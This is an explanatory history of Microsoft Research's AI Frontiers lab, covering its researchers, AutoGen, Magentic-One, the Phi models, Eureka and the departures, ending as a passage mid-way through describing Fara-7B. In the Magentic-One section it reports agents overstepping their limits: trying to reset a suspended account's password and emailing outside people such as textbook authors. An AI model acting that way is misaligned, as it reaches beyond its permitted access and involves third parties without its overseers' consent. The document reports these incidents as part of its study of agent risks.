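# The leading researchers of Microsoft Research's AI Frontiers lab: their work, arrivals and departures

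## How the lab was founded and who its leading researchers were

AI Frontiers was a lab in Microsoft Research (MSR), Microsoft's research organisation. It opened in October 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, and belonged to MSR until September 2026, when Microsoft moved it into Microsoft AI, the division that builds the company's own AI models. Its director was Ece Kamar, a computer scientist who had long studied how people and AI systems work together. About 50 people worked there, and they had no single site. MSR describes the lab as "non-geographical" in its biography of Kamar, and it advertised posts in both Redmond, Washington, and New York in a recruitment notice titled *Researcher*.

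The lab built small language models and AI agents, and it studied how AI systems fail. A small language model is cheap to run because it has few parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), here usually one to fifteen billion. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, files or code. Much of the lab's training relied on synthetic data, meaning examples written by AI models rather than people. Ahmed Awadallah, one of the lab's research managers, explained the appeal in Microsoft Research's *Panel Discussion* (2024). Until then, step-by-step problem solving had emerged only in very large models. But a small model reasons markedly better after training on solution strategies that a large model has written out for many different tasks, even though the small model learns no new facts.

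### Why Microsoft researchers wanted a new kind of lab

John Langford, a machine-learning researcher and one of the lab's founders, has given the fullest account of its origin in *The End of AI Frontiers* (2026). He writes that ChatGPT had made the usual way of working at MSR untenable. Other organisations were putting so much support and focus behind their research that one person with one clever idea would probably finish late. The result would also be unconvincing, because showing that a new method is worth pursuing requires comparing it with strong baselines (the best existing methods run under the same conditions), and one person could not assemble them. Several colleagues agreed, and together they organised AI Frontiers.

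They set up something between a hierarchy and a free-for-all, "mostly somewhere in the messy middle", as Langford puts it. He admits that disagreements were sometimes hard to resolve and that computing power was often very short. One practical product of the arrangement was a common code repository, open by default to everyone at MSR, with a working pipeline for training small models from scratch. Such pipelines take a great deal of work to develop, and Langford knew of at least four separate efforts to do so.

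Langford wrote this in November 2026, after leaving on bad terms with the new management, and may well have made the lab's original purpose sound more clear-cut than it was. But colleagues' remarks from the lab's early period support his account. In the January 2024 panel, Kamar told Microsoft Research that the new organisation did not exist to pursue independent research directions, and that it needed a coordinated understanding of how its projects connected. Rafah Hosn, the lab's group product manager, said in a Microsoft Research podcast that researchers had once been able to pilot an idea for three months and then take a year to turn it into a product, but that four other innovations would now overtake the idea within those first three months.

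The lab's early mission, as stated on Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* page, was to expand the "pareto frontier of AI capabilities, efficiency, and safety". A Pareto frontier is the set of best available trade-offs, where improving one quality means giving up some of another. A lab expands the frontier when it finds, say, a model that is as capable and safe as existing ones but costs a tenth as much to run, so small models had an obvious place in the mission. The statement also named three areas of work: foundation models (large general-purpose models that others build on), platforms for agents that learn, and evaluation.

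Kamar described these as fitting together in a pyramid. The bottom level was base models such as Phi, Microsoft's family of small language models. The second was further training that specialises a model for a domain, as in the Orca project, and the third was orchestration, in which software such as AutoGen splits a complex task among several agents. Kamar also wanted learning from use and evaluation at every level. Even the best models of early 2024 did not improve from use, though millions of people corrected them daily. Kamar compared evaluation to headlights. Testing a model on its own shows how models are progressing, but building reliable systems requires testing the whole stack, including prompts and orchestration, and Kamar thought the lab had to do both kinds of testing.

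### The people and their grades

At Microsoft, "principal researcher" is a grade and doesn't mean the head of a project, as "principal investigator" does at a university. Gagan Bansal's CV (Bansal, 2026) lists him as a senior researcher from January 2022 and a principal researcher from November 2025, with no change of employer or field. The lab's recruitment notice likewise advertised one job at "Multiple Levels", senior and principal. The higher grades are senior principal and partner, and managers have parallel titles. Several of the lab's most influential figures were therefore not called "principal researchers" when they were most influential, and Bansal co-led major projects while still a senior researcher.

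The table gives the latest role that public pages show for each person's time at Microsoft.

| Researcher | Role | Research line | July 2026 roster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ece Kamar | Corporate vice president and lab director | Reliable AI that works with people | Team |
| Ahmed Awadallah | Partner research manager | Training and specialising language models; multi-agent systems | Team |
| Besmira Nushi | Principal researcher | Failure analysis and evaluation | Not listed |
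| Adam Fourney | Senior principal researcher | Agents that collaborate with people; earlier, web search | Team |
| Gagan Bansal | Principal researcher | Multi-agent systems and human oversight of them | Team |
| Saleema Amershi | Partner research manager | Human-AI interaction; networks of agents | Team |
| Hamid Palangi | Researcher, exact grade in the lab not public | Language processing; reasoning over text and images | Not listed |
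| Vidhisha Balachandran | Senior researcher | Reliability and factual accuracy of language models | Not listed |
| Chi Wang | Principal researcher | Multi-agent frameworks; automated machine learning | Not listed |
| Sébastien Bubeck | Vice president, Microsoft GenAI | Small language models (Phi) | Not listed |

The last column is based on the lab page that Microsoft Research (2024) revised in July 2026. The page listed 53 names under "Team", which fits Langford's figure of about 50, and five under "Alumni". The five people marked "Not listed" appear under neither heading, which shows that they were no longer on the team but not when they left. The page's data still included their usernames in its display order, which suggests that the page once listed all five.

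Bubeck is an exception among these researchers because by January 2024, three months after the lab was founded, Bubeck had a title at Microsoft GenAI, not AI Frontiers. The panel still treated Phi as part of the lab's programme, so Bubeck is probably best described as a close collaborator whose models the lab built on.

### A shared background in human-AI interaction

Half of the ten had studied what happens when people rely on an AI system that is sometimes wrong, a question that predates chatbots. Amershi, Kamar and Nushi are all on the roster of Microsoft Research's Adaptive Systems and Interaction Group, alongside Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. Bansal interned at Microsoft Research under Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz in the summers of 2018 and 2019, and between 2019 and 2021 published four papers on human-AI teams whose co-authors included both Nushi and Kamar. Fourney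 worked with Amershi and Nushi on the group's best-known project. The other five had different research backgrounds. For example, Awadallah had worked on web search and summarisation, and Wang on software that chooses and tunes machine-learning models automatically.

That best-known project was *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019), in which Amershi, Weld and colleagues set out 18 design rules. Designers had always aimed for software that does the same thing each time a person presses the same button, but AI systems make mistakes and change their behaviour as they learn. The team condensed more than 150 existing recommendations into the rules and grouped them by when they apply: when a person first uses the system, during use, when the system is wrong, and over time. At first use, for instance, a system should make clear what it can do and how well. Over time it should learn from the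 user's behaviour, but "update and adapt cautiously".

To test the guidelines, the researchers asked 49 design practitioners to apply them to 20 popular AI products, such as music recommenders and voice assistants. The practitioners looked for places where a product followed or broke a guideline, and the researchers used their answers to find guidelines that were unclear or overlapped. This is decent evidence that working designers could understand the guidelines and use them on very different products, but it would take a different experiment to show that people make better decisions with a product that follows all 18. Microsoft credits the guidelines with helping to shape its Responsible AI Standard, the company's internal rulebook.

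In *Does the Whole Exceed its Part?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues ran an experiment on complementarity, in which a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. If each is right 80% of the time but on partly different questions, a person who always accepts the AI's answer will score 80%. The team can do better only if the person overrules the AI when it is wrong. Many researchers had hoped that explanations of the AI's answers would help people spot bad reasoning. Earlier studies had found that explanations improved results, but in those studies the AI alone outperformed both the person and the team, so people could improve just by deferring to it more often.

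The 2021 study removed that shortcut by using an AI about as accurate as the participants. In two sets of problems, participants judged whether a review was positive or negative, and in a third they answered questions from the American law-school admission test. Some saw only the AI's recommendation, while others also saw an explanation. The teams achieved complementarity, but explanations did not increase it. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong, which helped when the advice was good and hurt when it was bad.

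Bansal later summed up the study more hopefully on a personal website, saying that explanations improve decisions only when people have enough expertise to disagree with the model. That reading is plausible but goes a little beyond the main result, which concerns what explanations failed to do for the people tested. On either reading, a fluent justification can persuade users without informing them, and designers cannot tell whether this has happened by asking users if they found it helpful.

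*ToxiGen* (2022), on which Palangi and Kamar worked with Thomas Hartvigsen and others, addressed flaws in software that detects hate speech. Such software often flags harmless sentences merely because they mention a minority group. Online abuse targets these groups, so their names occur alongside abuse in the training data, and detectors learn to treat the names as signs of abuse. This reliance on particular words also makes detectors miss hateful statements that contain no slur. As a remedy, *ToxiGen* introduced a dataset of 274,000 toxic and benign statements about 13 minority groups, all written by a large language model.

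The researchers gave the model a handful of example statements of the kind they wanted, and it continued in the same vein. For part of the data, they also used a hate-speech detector as an adversary. The detector scored the model's options for the next words, and the procedure favoured wording that would mislead it, either hateful text that looked innocent or innocent text that looked hateful. On a difficult sample, human annotators agreed that 94.5% of the toxic examples were hate speech. Further training on the data also made a detector substantially better on three collections of human-written text. This result matters more, since a detector could in principle do well on machine-written examples by learning their quirks. Microsoft Research's *(De)ToxiGen* (2022) presented the work to a wider public that May, well over a year before synthetic data became central to the lab's models.

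### Nushi's error analysis

Nushi approached failure through measurement. A single accuracy score is an average that can hide a lot, so the basic method is to break it down by the conditions under which the system fails. In a biography for Microsoft Research, Nushi names Error Analysis, an open-source tool for finding and diagnosing a trained model's failures, as an example of this work.

In an invented example, a system that recognises pedestrians gets 900 of 1,000 test images right, so its accuracy is 90%. It gets 24 of the 800 daytime images wrong (3%) and 76 of the 200 night images wrong (38%). Of the night images, 80 are blurred and account for 60 errors, while the 120 sharp ones account for only 16. The system therefore fails on three quarters of blurred night images, which are 8% of the test set but account for 60% of all its mistakes. An engineer who knew only the overall accuracy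 would not know where to start. With the breakdown, the engineer can collect blurred night images, or have the system hand over to a person when it encounters such an image.

Breaking down the errors also changes what counts as an improvement. Suppose an updated version makes only 70 mistakes, for an accuracy of 93%, but 40 of them now occur in daytime. A driver who had learned to trust the system by day will be worse off then, even though overall accuracy rose. Bansal, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues studied this trade-off between performance and compatibility in a 2019 paper on updates in human-AI teams, and Nushi helped create a second open-source tool, BackwardCompatibilityML, to address it. After AI Frontiers opened, Nushi applied the approach to large language models, which led to Eureka, the lab's evaluation framework.

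### Kamar's research and responsible AI

Kamar's research combines these subjects. In a January 2018 podcast, Kamar discussed how people and machines complement each other and how human help can expose an AI system's blind spots. By 2023 Kamar was deputy director of MSR's Redmond lab and had experimented with GPT-4, OpenAI's large language model, before its release. In *Phase Transition in AI*, a 2024 conference talk, Kamar described moving from amazement at GPT-4 to studying the limitations of its whole generation of models. Kamar's stated aspiration for AI Frontiers that year still centered on people: systems that remember users, understand their goals and preferences, and act as long-term collaborators.

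Kamar also served as technical adviser to Microsoft's internal committee on AI, engineering and ethics. Microsoft's own biography of Kamar says that Kamar was "instrumental" in building the company's responsible-AI efforts, but it lists no policies or decisions, so Kamar's personal share is hard to judge from outside. The contributions of close colleagues are easier to trace. Amershi's guidelines contributed to the Responsible AI Standard, and Nushi helped produce open-source tools for reducing and tracking failures as part of Microsoft's Responsible AI Toolbox.

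## 2024: Chi Wang and Sébastien Bubeck leave Microsoft

Chi Wang and Sébastien Bubeck, the researchers most closely identified with two of the lab's early projects, left Microsoft in 2024. Wang had created AutoGen, the software for coordinating several agents, and worked at AI Frontiers until he left. Bubeck had led the Phi models and by then was already working in another part of Microsoft.

### From FLAML to AutoGen

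Before working on agents, Wang worked on automated machine learning, which finds a learning method and its settings, such as the number of decision trees, by trial and error. Each trial involves training a model. Wang built a free library for this, FLAML, with two Microsoft colleagues and Qingyun Wu, a former Microsoft Research intern who later became an assistant professor at Penn State University. The paper *FLAML* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) argued that existing tools spent too much time on slow trials that yielded little information.

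FLAML therefore starts with simple models and a sample of 10,000 rows. It estimates how much computing time each learning method will need for its next improvement, then picks a method at random, favouring those that need less. If the estimates are 10 seconds for one method and 40 for another, it picks the first four times in five. It still sometimes picks the second because the estimates are rough. FLAML then either tries new settings or retrains with the current ones on more data, whichever looks faster, and updates its estimates.

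In one run, FLAML's first trial was a four-tree model that took three seconds, and it did not reach 1,312 trees until its 27th trial. A rival tool with the same options took 1,177 seconds on its second trial, a model with 17,863 trees. On 62% to 83% of 53 datasets, depending on the competitor, FLAML's results after one minute were at least as good as the competitor's after ten. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that the other tools were not primarily designed for such short time limits.

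Wang and Wu then turned to GPT-3. In an undated interview with Forward Future, an AI publication, Wang recalled seeing "immense potential" in tuning the settings a language model uses to generate answers. The two began with mathematics problems, partly because the answers are easy to check, and had one agent write code while a second checked or debugged it. AutoGen started inside FLAML in March 2023 and moved to its own repository that October, the month AI Frontiers opened.

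### How AutoGen works

AutoGen is a multi-agent framework, meaning software for building applications in which several agents exchange messages to finish a task. *AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) defines an agent as anything that receives messages and replies to them, whether a language model, a tool or a person produces the reply. By default, an agent answers each message automatically until the conversation meets a stopping condition, such as a closing word or a maximum number of replies. Developers can therefore set up the agents and let the conversation determine the next step, rather than program the whole sequence.

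The simplest arrangement has two agents. An assistant, which runs on a language model, writes code. A "user proxy" stands in for the user: it runs the code and sends back the result. A copy of AutoGen's 2024 introduction on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, uses the example of charting the year's change in Nvidia's and Tesla's share prices. A run might go like this:

1. The user proxy passes the request to the assistant, which writes a program to download the prices and draw the chart.
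2. The user proxy runs the program. It fails because a software package is missing, so the user proxy returns the error message.
3. The assistant replies with a command that installs the package. The user proxy runs the command and then the program.
4. The chart shows prices in dollars. The person watching steps in and asks for percentages.
5. The assistant revises the program, the user proxy draws the new chart, and the assistant sends the closing word.

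The developer decides when the person gets a turn: at every reply, only when the conversation is about to end, or never.

Larger groups of agents can use a manager. It prompts a language model with the conversation so far to pick the next agent to speak, sends that agent's response to all the others and repeats. This suits tasks where nobody can predict which specialist the group will need next.

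Wu and colleagues also tested whether dividing work among agents helps. In a supply-chain application, a manager might ask what would happen if a coffee company stopped shipping from one supplier to one roastery. A Commander agent passes the question to a Writer agent, which writes code to calculate the answer. A Safeguard agent checks the code before the Commander runs it, and the Writer then explains the result, such as a 10.5% rise in total costs. The team compared this design with a single agent that both wrote and checked the code, using 100 coding tasks, half of them unsafe. Separate agents raised the F1 score, which accounts for both missed dangers and false alarms, for spotting unsafe code by 8% with GPT-4 and by 35% with the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo.

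The gap between those two figures suggests that AutoGen helped partly by compensating for weak models, an advantage that could shrink as models improved. But AutoGen also reduced programming work, cutting the supply-chain application's core code from more than 430 lines to 100.

Developers adopted AutoGen quickly. Kamar told Microsoft Research in January 2024 that in under a month it had collected 15,000 stars on GitHub, a code-hosting site where users star projects they like. That March, Wang (2024) reported in *What's new in AutoGen?* that an AutoGen team had just taken first place at all three difficulty levels of GAIA, a test whose questions require tools and several steps. The drug company Novo Nordisk was using AutoGen to build a data-analysis system.

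### Wang's departure and the split over AutoGen

No public source gives the day Wang left Microsoft, but he probably left in the summer or early autumn. He gave the March 2024 talk as a principal researcher in AI Frontiers. SciPy's speaker page, *Chi Wang* (2024), still listed him at Microsoft Research for a conference on 10 July, though the biography may have been out of date by then. *Microsoft Autogen Has Split in 2... Wait 3... No, 4 Parts* (Saplin, 2024) reports that some of AutoGen's creators parted ways with Microsoft in September and made a fork, a copy of the project that they then developed separately.

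Wang went to Google DeepMind as a senior staff researcher, according to Forward Future. He has since left that job too. The Siebel School of Computing and Data Science's *Chi Wang*, a 2026 award biography, says he "previously" worked at DeepMind, but gives no dates and names no new employer. Meanwhile, Wang and Wu have kept running the fork, which they named AG2 in November 2024. An investor, Pioneer Square Labs, lists Wu as AG2's chief executive and Wang as co-founder, under the year 2025.

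After the separation, AG2 kept the project's Discord chat server and control of pyautogen, the package through which many developers installed AutoGen. Three days after AG2's announcement, Microsoft warned users in *Clearing Up AutoGen Fork Confusion* (2024) that the current pyautogen package had no connection with Microsoft's AutoGen project. Many of Microsoft's own developers could no longer post on the Discord server. Microsoft later regained control of the package and announced this in the package's description, *pyautogen*.

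The two sides also disagreed about who could call themselves AutoGen's creators. In the comments under Saplin's article, Bansal objected to the phrase "original creators" because only some of them had made AG2 and only one full-time Microsoft employee had left the team. Marc Sweet, a Microsoft architect of the new version, accused that former employee of implying that AG2 was the official project. Microsoft said in a GitHub reply, *Clarification Regarding AutoGen Forks*, that more than 20 of its staff had spent some or all of their time on AutoGen over the past year.

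Both descriptions have some merit. In Ecosyste.ms' *ag2*, a copy of AG2's code history, Wang has 390 contributions under one account, more than anyone else, and Wu has 222. But the history covers 403 contributors and includes work done after the split. Counts of code changes also leave out much of what researchers such as Bansal, the AutoGen paper's second author, contributed.

Microsoft had technical reasons for rewriting AutoGen. According to *AutoGen v0.4*, its January 2025 announcement of the new version, users had struggled with the original's architecture, inefficient programming interface, and limited tools for debugging and intervening. In version 0.2, agents worked in a chat and waited for one another's replies. In version 0.4, messages are asynchronous, so an agent can send one and keep working while others respond to events as they arrive. Agents can then run on different machines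 and in different programming languages, and developers can trace agents' messages or pause the agents.

Programs written for version 0.2 would not run on 0.4 without changes, although Microsoft kept a layer with familiar components and published a migration guide. Microsoft said in its FAQ that several of its teams had worked on the redesign internally "for some time" before making it public in October 2024. This was a significant choice for a project with hundreds of outside contributors. Whether it influenced Wang's decision to leave is not public.

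The AG2 founders based their case on governance as much as on code. Wu told Forward Future that "big corporations have their own priorities", which can slow a project or steer it away from what its community needs. AG2 promised open governance and, in a later comparison with Microsoft's software, emphasised full backward compatibility, so that teams could keep the programs they had already written. The comparison is promotional, but backward compatibility does benefit anyone with a working 0.2 application.

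Later events partly supported both sides. AG2 eventually found that the original design made it hard to meet some needs of production systems cleanly, and cited this as a large part of its reason for starting its own redesign, AG2 Beta. The beta is due to become version 1.0, while the older design continues as "AG2 Classic". Microsoft's diagnosis of the old architecture therefore looks largely right. But Microsoft stopped developing its own replacement less than a year after launching it, which is the kind of change in corporate priorities that Wu had described.

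### From AutoGen to Microsoft Agent Framework

Microsoft already had a second toolkit, Semantic Kernel, for which business customers could buy support. In November 2024 Henry (2024), a Microsoft product manager, promised a way to bring AutoGen applications into it. Saplin took such announcements to mean that Microsoft would soon leave AutoGen's maintenance to volunteers. Sweet denied this and said that investment in AutoGen was growing.

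In October 2025 Microsoft merged the two toolkits into a new product, Microsoft Agent Framework. Eric Zhu, who maintained AutoGen and had co-written the original paper, announced the merger in Microsoft's *AutoGen Update*. By then AutoGen had 559 contributors and more than 50,000 stars. Zhu wrote that AutoGen would still get critical bug fixes and security patches but no significant new features.

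Microsoft (2026) released version 1.0 of the new framework on 3 April 2026 and urged AutoGen users to move to it. A later notice on the old project's front page, Microsoft's *AutoGen*, states that AutoGen is in maintenance mode and "community managed going forward". Saplin's early reading proved right. The new framework still keeps much of AutoGen's design, and its ways of coordinating agents include group chat and a pattern named after Magentic-One.

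### Magentic-One

Fourney, Bansal, Amershi and colleagues presented Magentic-One in November 2024, within weeks of the split. Magentic-One was a ready-made team of agents for open-ended tasks on the web and in files, whereas AutoGen gave developers parts for building their own teams. Its lead agent, the Orchestrator, directed four specialists: one operated a web browser, one read files, one wrote code and one ran it.

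AutoGen's group-chat manager mainly chose which agent spoke next. The Orchestrator also kept two written records, called ledgers. The task ledger listed known facts, facts to look up or work out, educated guesses and a plan. After each step, the Orchestrator used the progress ledger to check whether the task was finished and whether the team was repeating itself, and to decide which agent should do what next. If the team stalled for too long, the Orchestrator revised the task ledger and started again with a new plan.

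Suppose someone asks which of three museums has the cheapest family ticket. The task ledger lists the three prices as facts to look up. The browsing agent finds two of them but keeps returning to a broken page for the third. The Orchestrator records the loop in the progress ledger and writes a new plan, perhaps to have the file-reading agent look for the price in the museum's brochure.

Magentic-One answered 38% of GAIA's test questions correctly and completed about 33% of tasks on WebArena, which uses working copies of websites such as shops and forums. People score about 92% and 78% on these tests, respectively. The results were competitive for late 2024, although agents have since scored much higher. The ledgers seem to have mattered, since performance on a set of GAIA questions fell by 31% when the researchers replaced the Orchestrator with a simpler one.

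The experiments also exposed risks that the scores do not measure. Because of a faulty configuration, the agents once repeatedly failed to log in to a test website until it suspended the account, and they then tried to reset the password. In other cases, agents tried to get help from people outside the experiment, for example by emailing textbook authors. These attempts failed because the agents lacked the necessary accounts or tools, or because a human observer stopped them.

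Bansal, Zhu and Awadallah, who co-wrote the 2023 AutoGen paper, also worked on Magentic-One, so the lab's work on groups of agents continued after Wang left. The lab's later agents, Magentic-UI and Fara, came out of this work.

### Bubeck, "Sparks" and the Phi models

Bubeck had been an assistant professor at Princeton before spending a decade at Microsoft Research. He became widely known in March 2023 through *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which he wrote with 13 colleagues, including Kamar and Palangi. They had early access to GPT-4 and gave it unfamiliar problems, reasoning that it could not have memorised the answers. In one, it had to explain how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably. Its answer was to lay the eggs on the book in a three-by-three grid and place the laptop on top.

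From many such examples, the team concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early, incomplete form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with broad abilities at a human level. They admitted that their method was subjective and informal. Outsiders could not repeat the tests on the same version of the model because OpenAI had not released it. The paper is better evidence of the range of GPT-4's abilities than of their reliability.

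To Bubeck, GPT-4 had shown that a very large network, a great deal of data and a great deal of computing could produce something like human reasoning, but not which of the three was necessary. The Phi models tested whether better data could replace much of the rest. In the January 2024 panel with Microsoft Research, Bubeck said that the most useful training text is dense with reasoning. A textbook constantly requires the reader to work something out, whereas a novel does so only occasionally. He admitted that "textbook quality" was a little fuzzy. Nobody writes textbooks on common sense, so for Phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the team had to devise training text that would teach it.

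The idea's clearest early success came in June 2023 with the first model, phi-1. It had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on filtered web text and on textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. It solved 50.6% of the 164 short programming problems in HumanEval on the first attempt. StarCoder, an open model about twelve times larger and trained on far more text, solved 33.6%.

Bubeck estimated that such data reduced the computing needed to reach a given benchmark score by a factor of a thousand. But synthetic exercises can resemble those in a test even if nobody copies the test, so a model may improve more on benchmarks than in the abilities they are supposed to measure. Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, a data company, checked for this in 2024 by writing new school arithmetic problems in the style of a popular benchmark. Several Phi models did worse on the new problems than on the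 old ones, a sign of overfitting, although they still solved many of the new ones. The models could therefore reason to some extent, but their benchmark scores probably somewhat overstated their ability.

### Bubeck's move to OpenAI and the release of Phi-4

Bubeck had been a vice president in Microsoft's GenAI group since at least January 2024, so he did not move to OpenAI directly from AI Frontiers. But the lab still lost an important collaborator. When the host of the January 2024 panel mentioned Kamar's new leadership role, Kamar replied that Bubeck and Awadallah shared in it.

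Microsoft confirmed on 14 October 2024 that Bubeck was leaving for OpenAI. *Microsoft artificial intelligence VP Bubeck to join OpenAI* (Bass, 2024) notes that Microsoft was both OpenAI's largest investor and its rival. The company said that Bubeck wanted to further his work toward AGI and that it looked forward to "continuing our relationship through his work with OpenAI". *Microsoft VP of AI research leaves to join OpenAI* (Srinivasaragavan, 2024) reports that, according to Microsoft, most of his Phi colleagues were staying to develop the models. Neither article names those who stayed or any who left.

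Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model trained in large part on synthetic data, followed in December. It scored 56.1% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 50.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. To address doubts about whether test questions had leaked into the training data, the team also tested it on American mathematics competitions held in November 2024, after they had finished collecting that data, and it did well. Good data could evidently make up for small size in much of reasoning, but a small model still had little room to store facts, and Phi-4 answered only about 3% of questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

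The Phi-4 report lists Bubeck as an author, and much of the work must have preceded his departure. The model's release two months later therefore shows that the project continued after he left, but it is weak evidence of how well the team could design a new model without him. Microsoft later built Phi-4-reasoning on Phi-4. Bubeck is now a member of OpenAI's technical staff, according to the Computer History Museum's *Sébastien Bubeck*.

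## Late 2024 to summer 2026: new and departing researchers, and the turn to trained agents

In September 2024, the month some of AutoGen's creators broke away from Microsoft, the lab's evaluation researchers published a critique of how companies compare AI models. Three of those evaluation researchers left over the next two years. During the same period, the lab shifted its main effort from writing software around other companies' models to training its own agents.

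### Eureka

In *EUREKA*, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2024) pointed out that leading models already scored above 85% on many of the tests that companies reported at launch. A new model might beat an old one by a point or two, which shows little about where either fails. The team therefore chose tests on which roughly half or more of the models scored under 80%, then broke down each score by type of question. This approach closely follows earlier error analysis by Nushi, who was a co-author, as were Palangi, Vibhav Vineet and Neel Joshi.

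They ran 12 models on eight benchmarks, four of which used images, and found no overall winner. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate at ordering objects by depth, Gemini 1.5 Pro at ordering them by height, and GPT-4o at detecting objects. A single ranking would require weighting each skill, and the weights depend on what the buyer wants to do. The models also shared some weaknesses. For example, they all did worse on questions that required reasoning over a text as the text grew longer, although they had looked equally good at finding one planted fact in a long document.

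The team also gave models the same prompt three times, with the randomness setting at zero. Gemini 1.5 Pro's three answers differed on 26% of a sample of university-level questions with images, while Llama 3 70B was almost perfectly consistent. Two models with the same average score can therefore be very different to build a product on. In several cases, regressions between versions of Claude, GPT or Llama exceeded 10%. Language models thus had the same compatibility problem that Nushi, Bansal and Kamar had studied in 2019.

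Tests chosen because current models fail them will make every model look weak, and all 12 models are now out of date. The method remains more useful than the results, partly because the team released its code and logs for others to reuse.

### Does longer reasoning help?

By early 2025 several companies were selling reasoning models, which produce a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. This is a form of inference-time scaling, in which a trained model uses more computing on each question. Most of the evidence that it worked came from mathematics. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested it more broadly, on eight tasks that included graduate-level science, calendar planning, mazes and two kinds of very hard search problem. They compared five reasoning models with four conventional ones. Nushi, Joshi, Vineet and Langford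 were co-authors.

Reasoning models did better on every task, but their advantage shrank as the problems became harder. Longer answers were not reliably better. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored within about three percentage points of each other, but R1 used at least five times as many tokens (the word fragments that make up a model's output). An unusually long answer was sometimes a sign that the model was struggling.

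To estimate how much the models could still improve, the team drew five answers from each and counted a question as solved if any of them was right. On GPQA, the science test, GPT-4o had the lowest score of any model by this measure, but it was still within 3.5 points of the best reasoning model's ordinary score. Balachandran and colleagues took such narrow gaps as a sign that conventional models could nearly match reasoning models if they learned to recognise their own correct answers.

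That probably gives GPT-4o too much credit. GPQA questions have four options, so five random guesses would include the right answer 76% of the time. On 3SAT, a logic problem in which the model must construct a solution, lucky guesses are much rarer, and the gap stayed large. There is stronger evidence that better automatic checking would be valuable, since every model gained when a perfect checker chose among its answers. Awadallah's group soon needed such checking to decide which examples were good enough to train on.

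### Palangi, Nushi and Balachandran leave

Palangi was probably the first to leave. A footnote in *EUREKA*, from September 2024, describes one co-author as "Currently at Google", and Google has a staff page titled *Hamid Palangi*. The page lists a 2026 conference paper on improving the prompts and structure of multi-agent systems, a subject close to AutoGen.

Nushi moved to the chip company NVIDIA in 2025. The scaling study listed Nushi at Microsoft Research that April, and by October *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) listed Nushi at NVIDIA. The later paper addresses the doubt about benchmark scores that had followed the Phi models.

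Its method, CoDeC, measures the probability a model assigns to a piece of text, then measures it again after giving the model other examples from the same dataset. The examples usually raise the probability if the dataset is unfamiliar, but often lower it if the model has memorised the dataset, because they disrupt the memorised sequence. The contamination score is the share of items whose probability falls, and it almost perfectly separated datasets that models had trained on from those they had not. Nushi was still working on evaluation after changing employers.

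SCAI's *Vidhisha Balachandran* (2025), a contributor page for a Singapore conference on AI, still described Balachandran as a senior researcher in AI Frontiers on 26 April 2025. By July 2026, Balachandran was no longer on the team's roster. No public source gives a departure date or new employer, and none of the three has publicly explained why they left.

Four of Eureka's nine authors were still on the July 2026 roster: Joshi, Vineet, Eduardo Salinas and Safoora Yousefi. Microsoft Research lists Vineet as a co-author of an April 2026 paper on finding the step at which a web agent goes wrong. The lab thus continued its evaluation work after the people best known for it had left, but shifted from comparing other companies' models to testing agents.

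Fewer AutoGen veterans remained as well. The roster lists Victor Dibia, who had worked on Magentic-One, under "Alumni". Eric Zhu, who announced AutoGen's merger into Microsoft Agent Framework, appears under neither heading, which could reflect a move within Microsoft.

### The new researchers

Dimitris Papailiopoulos came from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, where he was a professor studying machine learning theory and how language models learn to reason. He had joined by April 2025, when he co-wrote the Phi-4-reasoning paper. He also took up some of the lab's evaluation work, co-writing a May 2026 paper on open-world evaluations of AI with Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and others.

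Aravind Rajeswaran, previously a research scientist at Meta, was at Microsoft by November 2025. At Meta he worked on robots and on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. Hussein Mozannar arrived in 2024 after a doctorate at MIT on when an AI system should hand a decision to a person. He linked the lab's two main groups, leading data generation for Awadallah's latest agents and working with Amershi, Fourney and Bansal on tools for supervising agents.

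### Awadallah's path from Orca to Phi-4-reasoning

Awadallah had moved from web search to studying how much a small model can learn from a large one. Many small models of early 2023 were trained on a larger model's short answers and picked up its style more than its reasoning. That June, Awadallah, Palangi and colleagues presented Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that learned from explanations instead. They told GPT-4 to think step by step, or to explain as if to a five-year-old, and trained Orca on its responses.

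For Orca 2, which followed in November 2023, they gave the large model detailed instructions on how to approach each task. They trained the small model on only the tasks and answers, without those instructions, so it had to learn which approach suited which problem.

Both models needed a supply of good prompts. AgentInstruct, from July 2024, generated prompts as well as responses. Groups of agents took raw material such as textbook pages and code, reworked it, wrote questions about it and made the questions harder. The team produced about 25 million pairs of prompts and responses and used them to train Mistral 7B, an open model. The resulting model scored 54% higher on school arithmetic problems than the version Mistral had tuned to follow instructions.

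Phi-4-reasoning, released in April 2025, applied the same idea to long chains of reasoning. The team trained Phi-4 on solutions by OpenAI's o3-mini to more than 1.4 million prompts, favouring problems at the limit of Phi-4's ability. A second version was also trained with a short round of reinforcement learning on about 6,000 mathematics problems. Its score on AIME 2025 rose from 63% to 78%, but its answers also became about 50% longer. Nushi and Balachandran helped write the report, one of their last known projects at the lab.

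### Fara-7B

A computer-use agent operates a computer from screenshots by clicking, typing and scrolling. The web has plenty of text but hardly any records of people using a computer that include each click and the reason for it. In *Fara-7B*, Awadallah, Lara and colleagues (2025) described a way to generate such records and a seven-billion-parameter computer-use agent trained on them.

In the process, called FaraGen, a language model proposes a task based on a real web page. Given a film's page on a ticketing site, for example, it might propose booking two tickets at a particular New York cinema. Two agents adapted from Magentic-One, the Orchestrator and a browsing agent called the WebSurfer, then attempt the task. They must stop at any "critical point", such as making a purchase, sending a message or entering personal details, unless a user has approved the step. Another language model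 could play that user during data generation.

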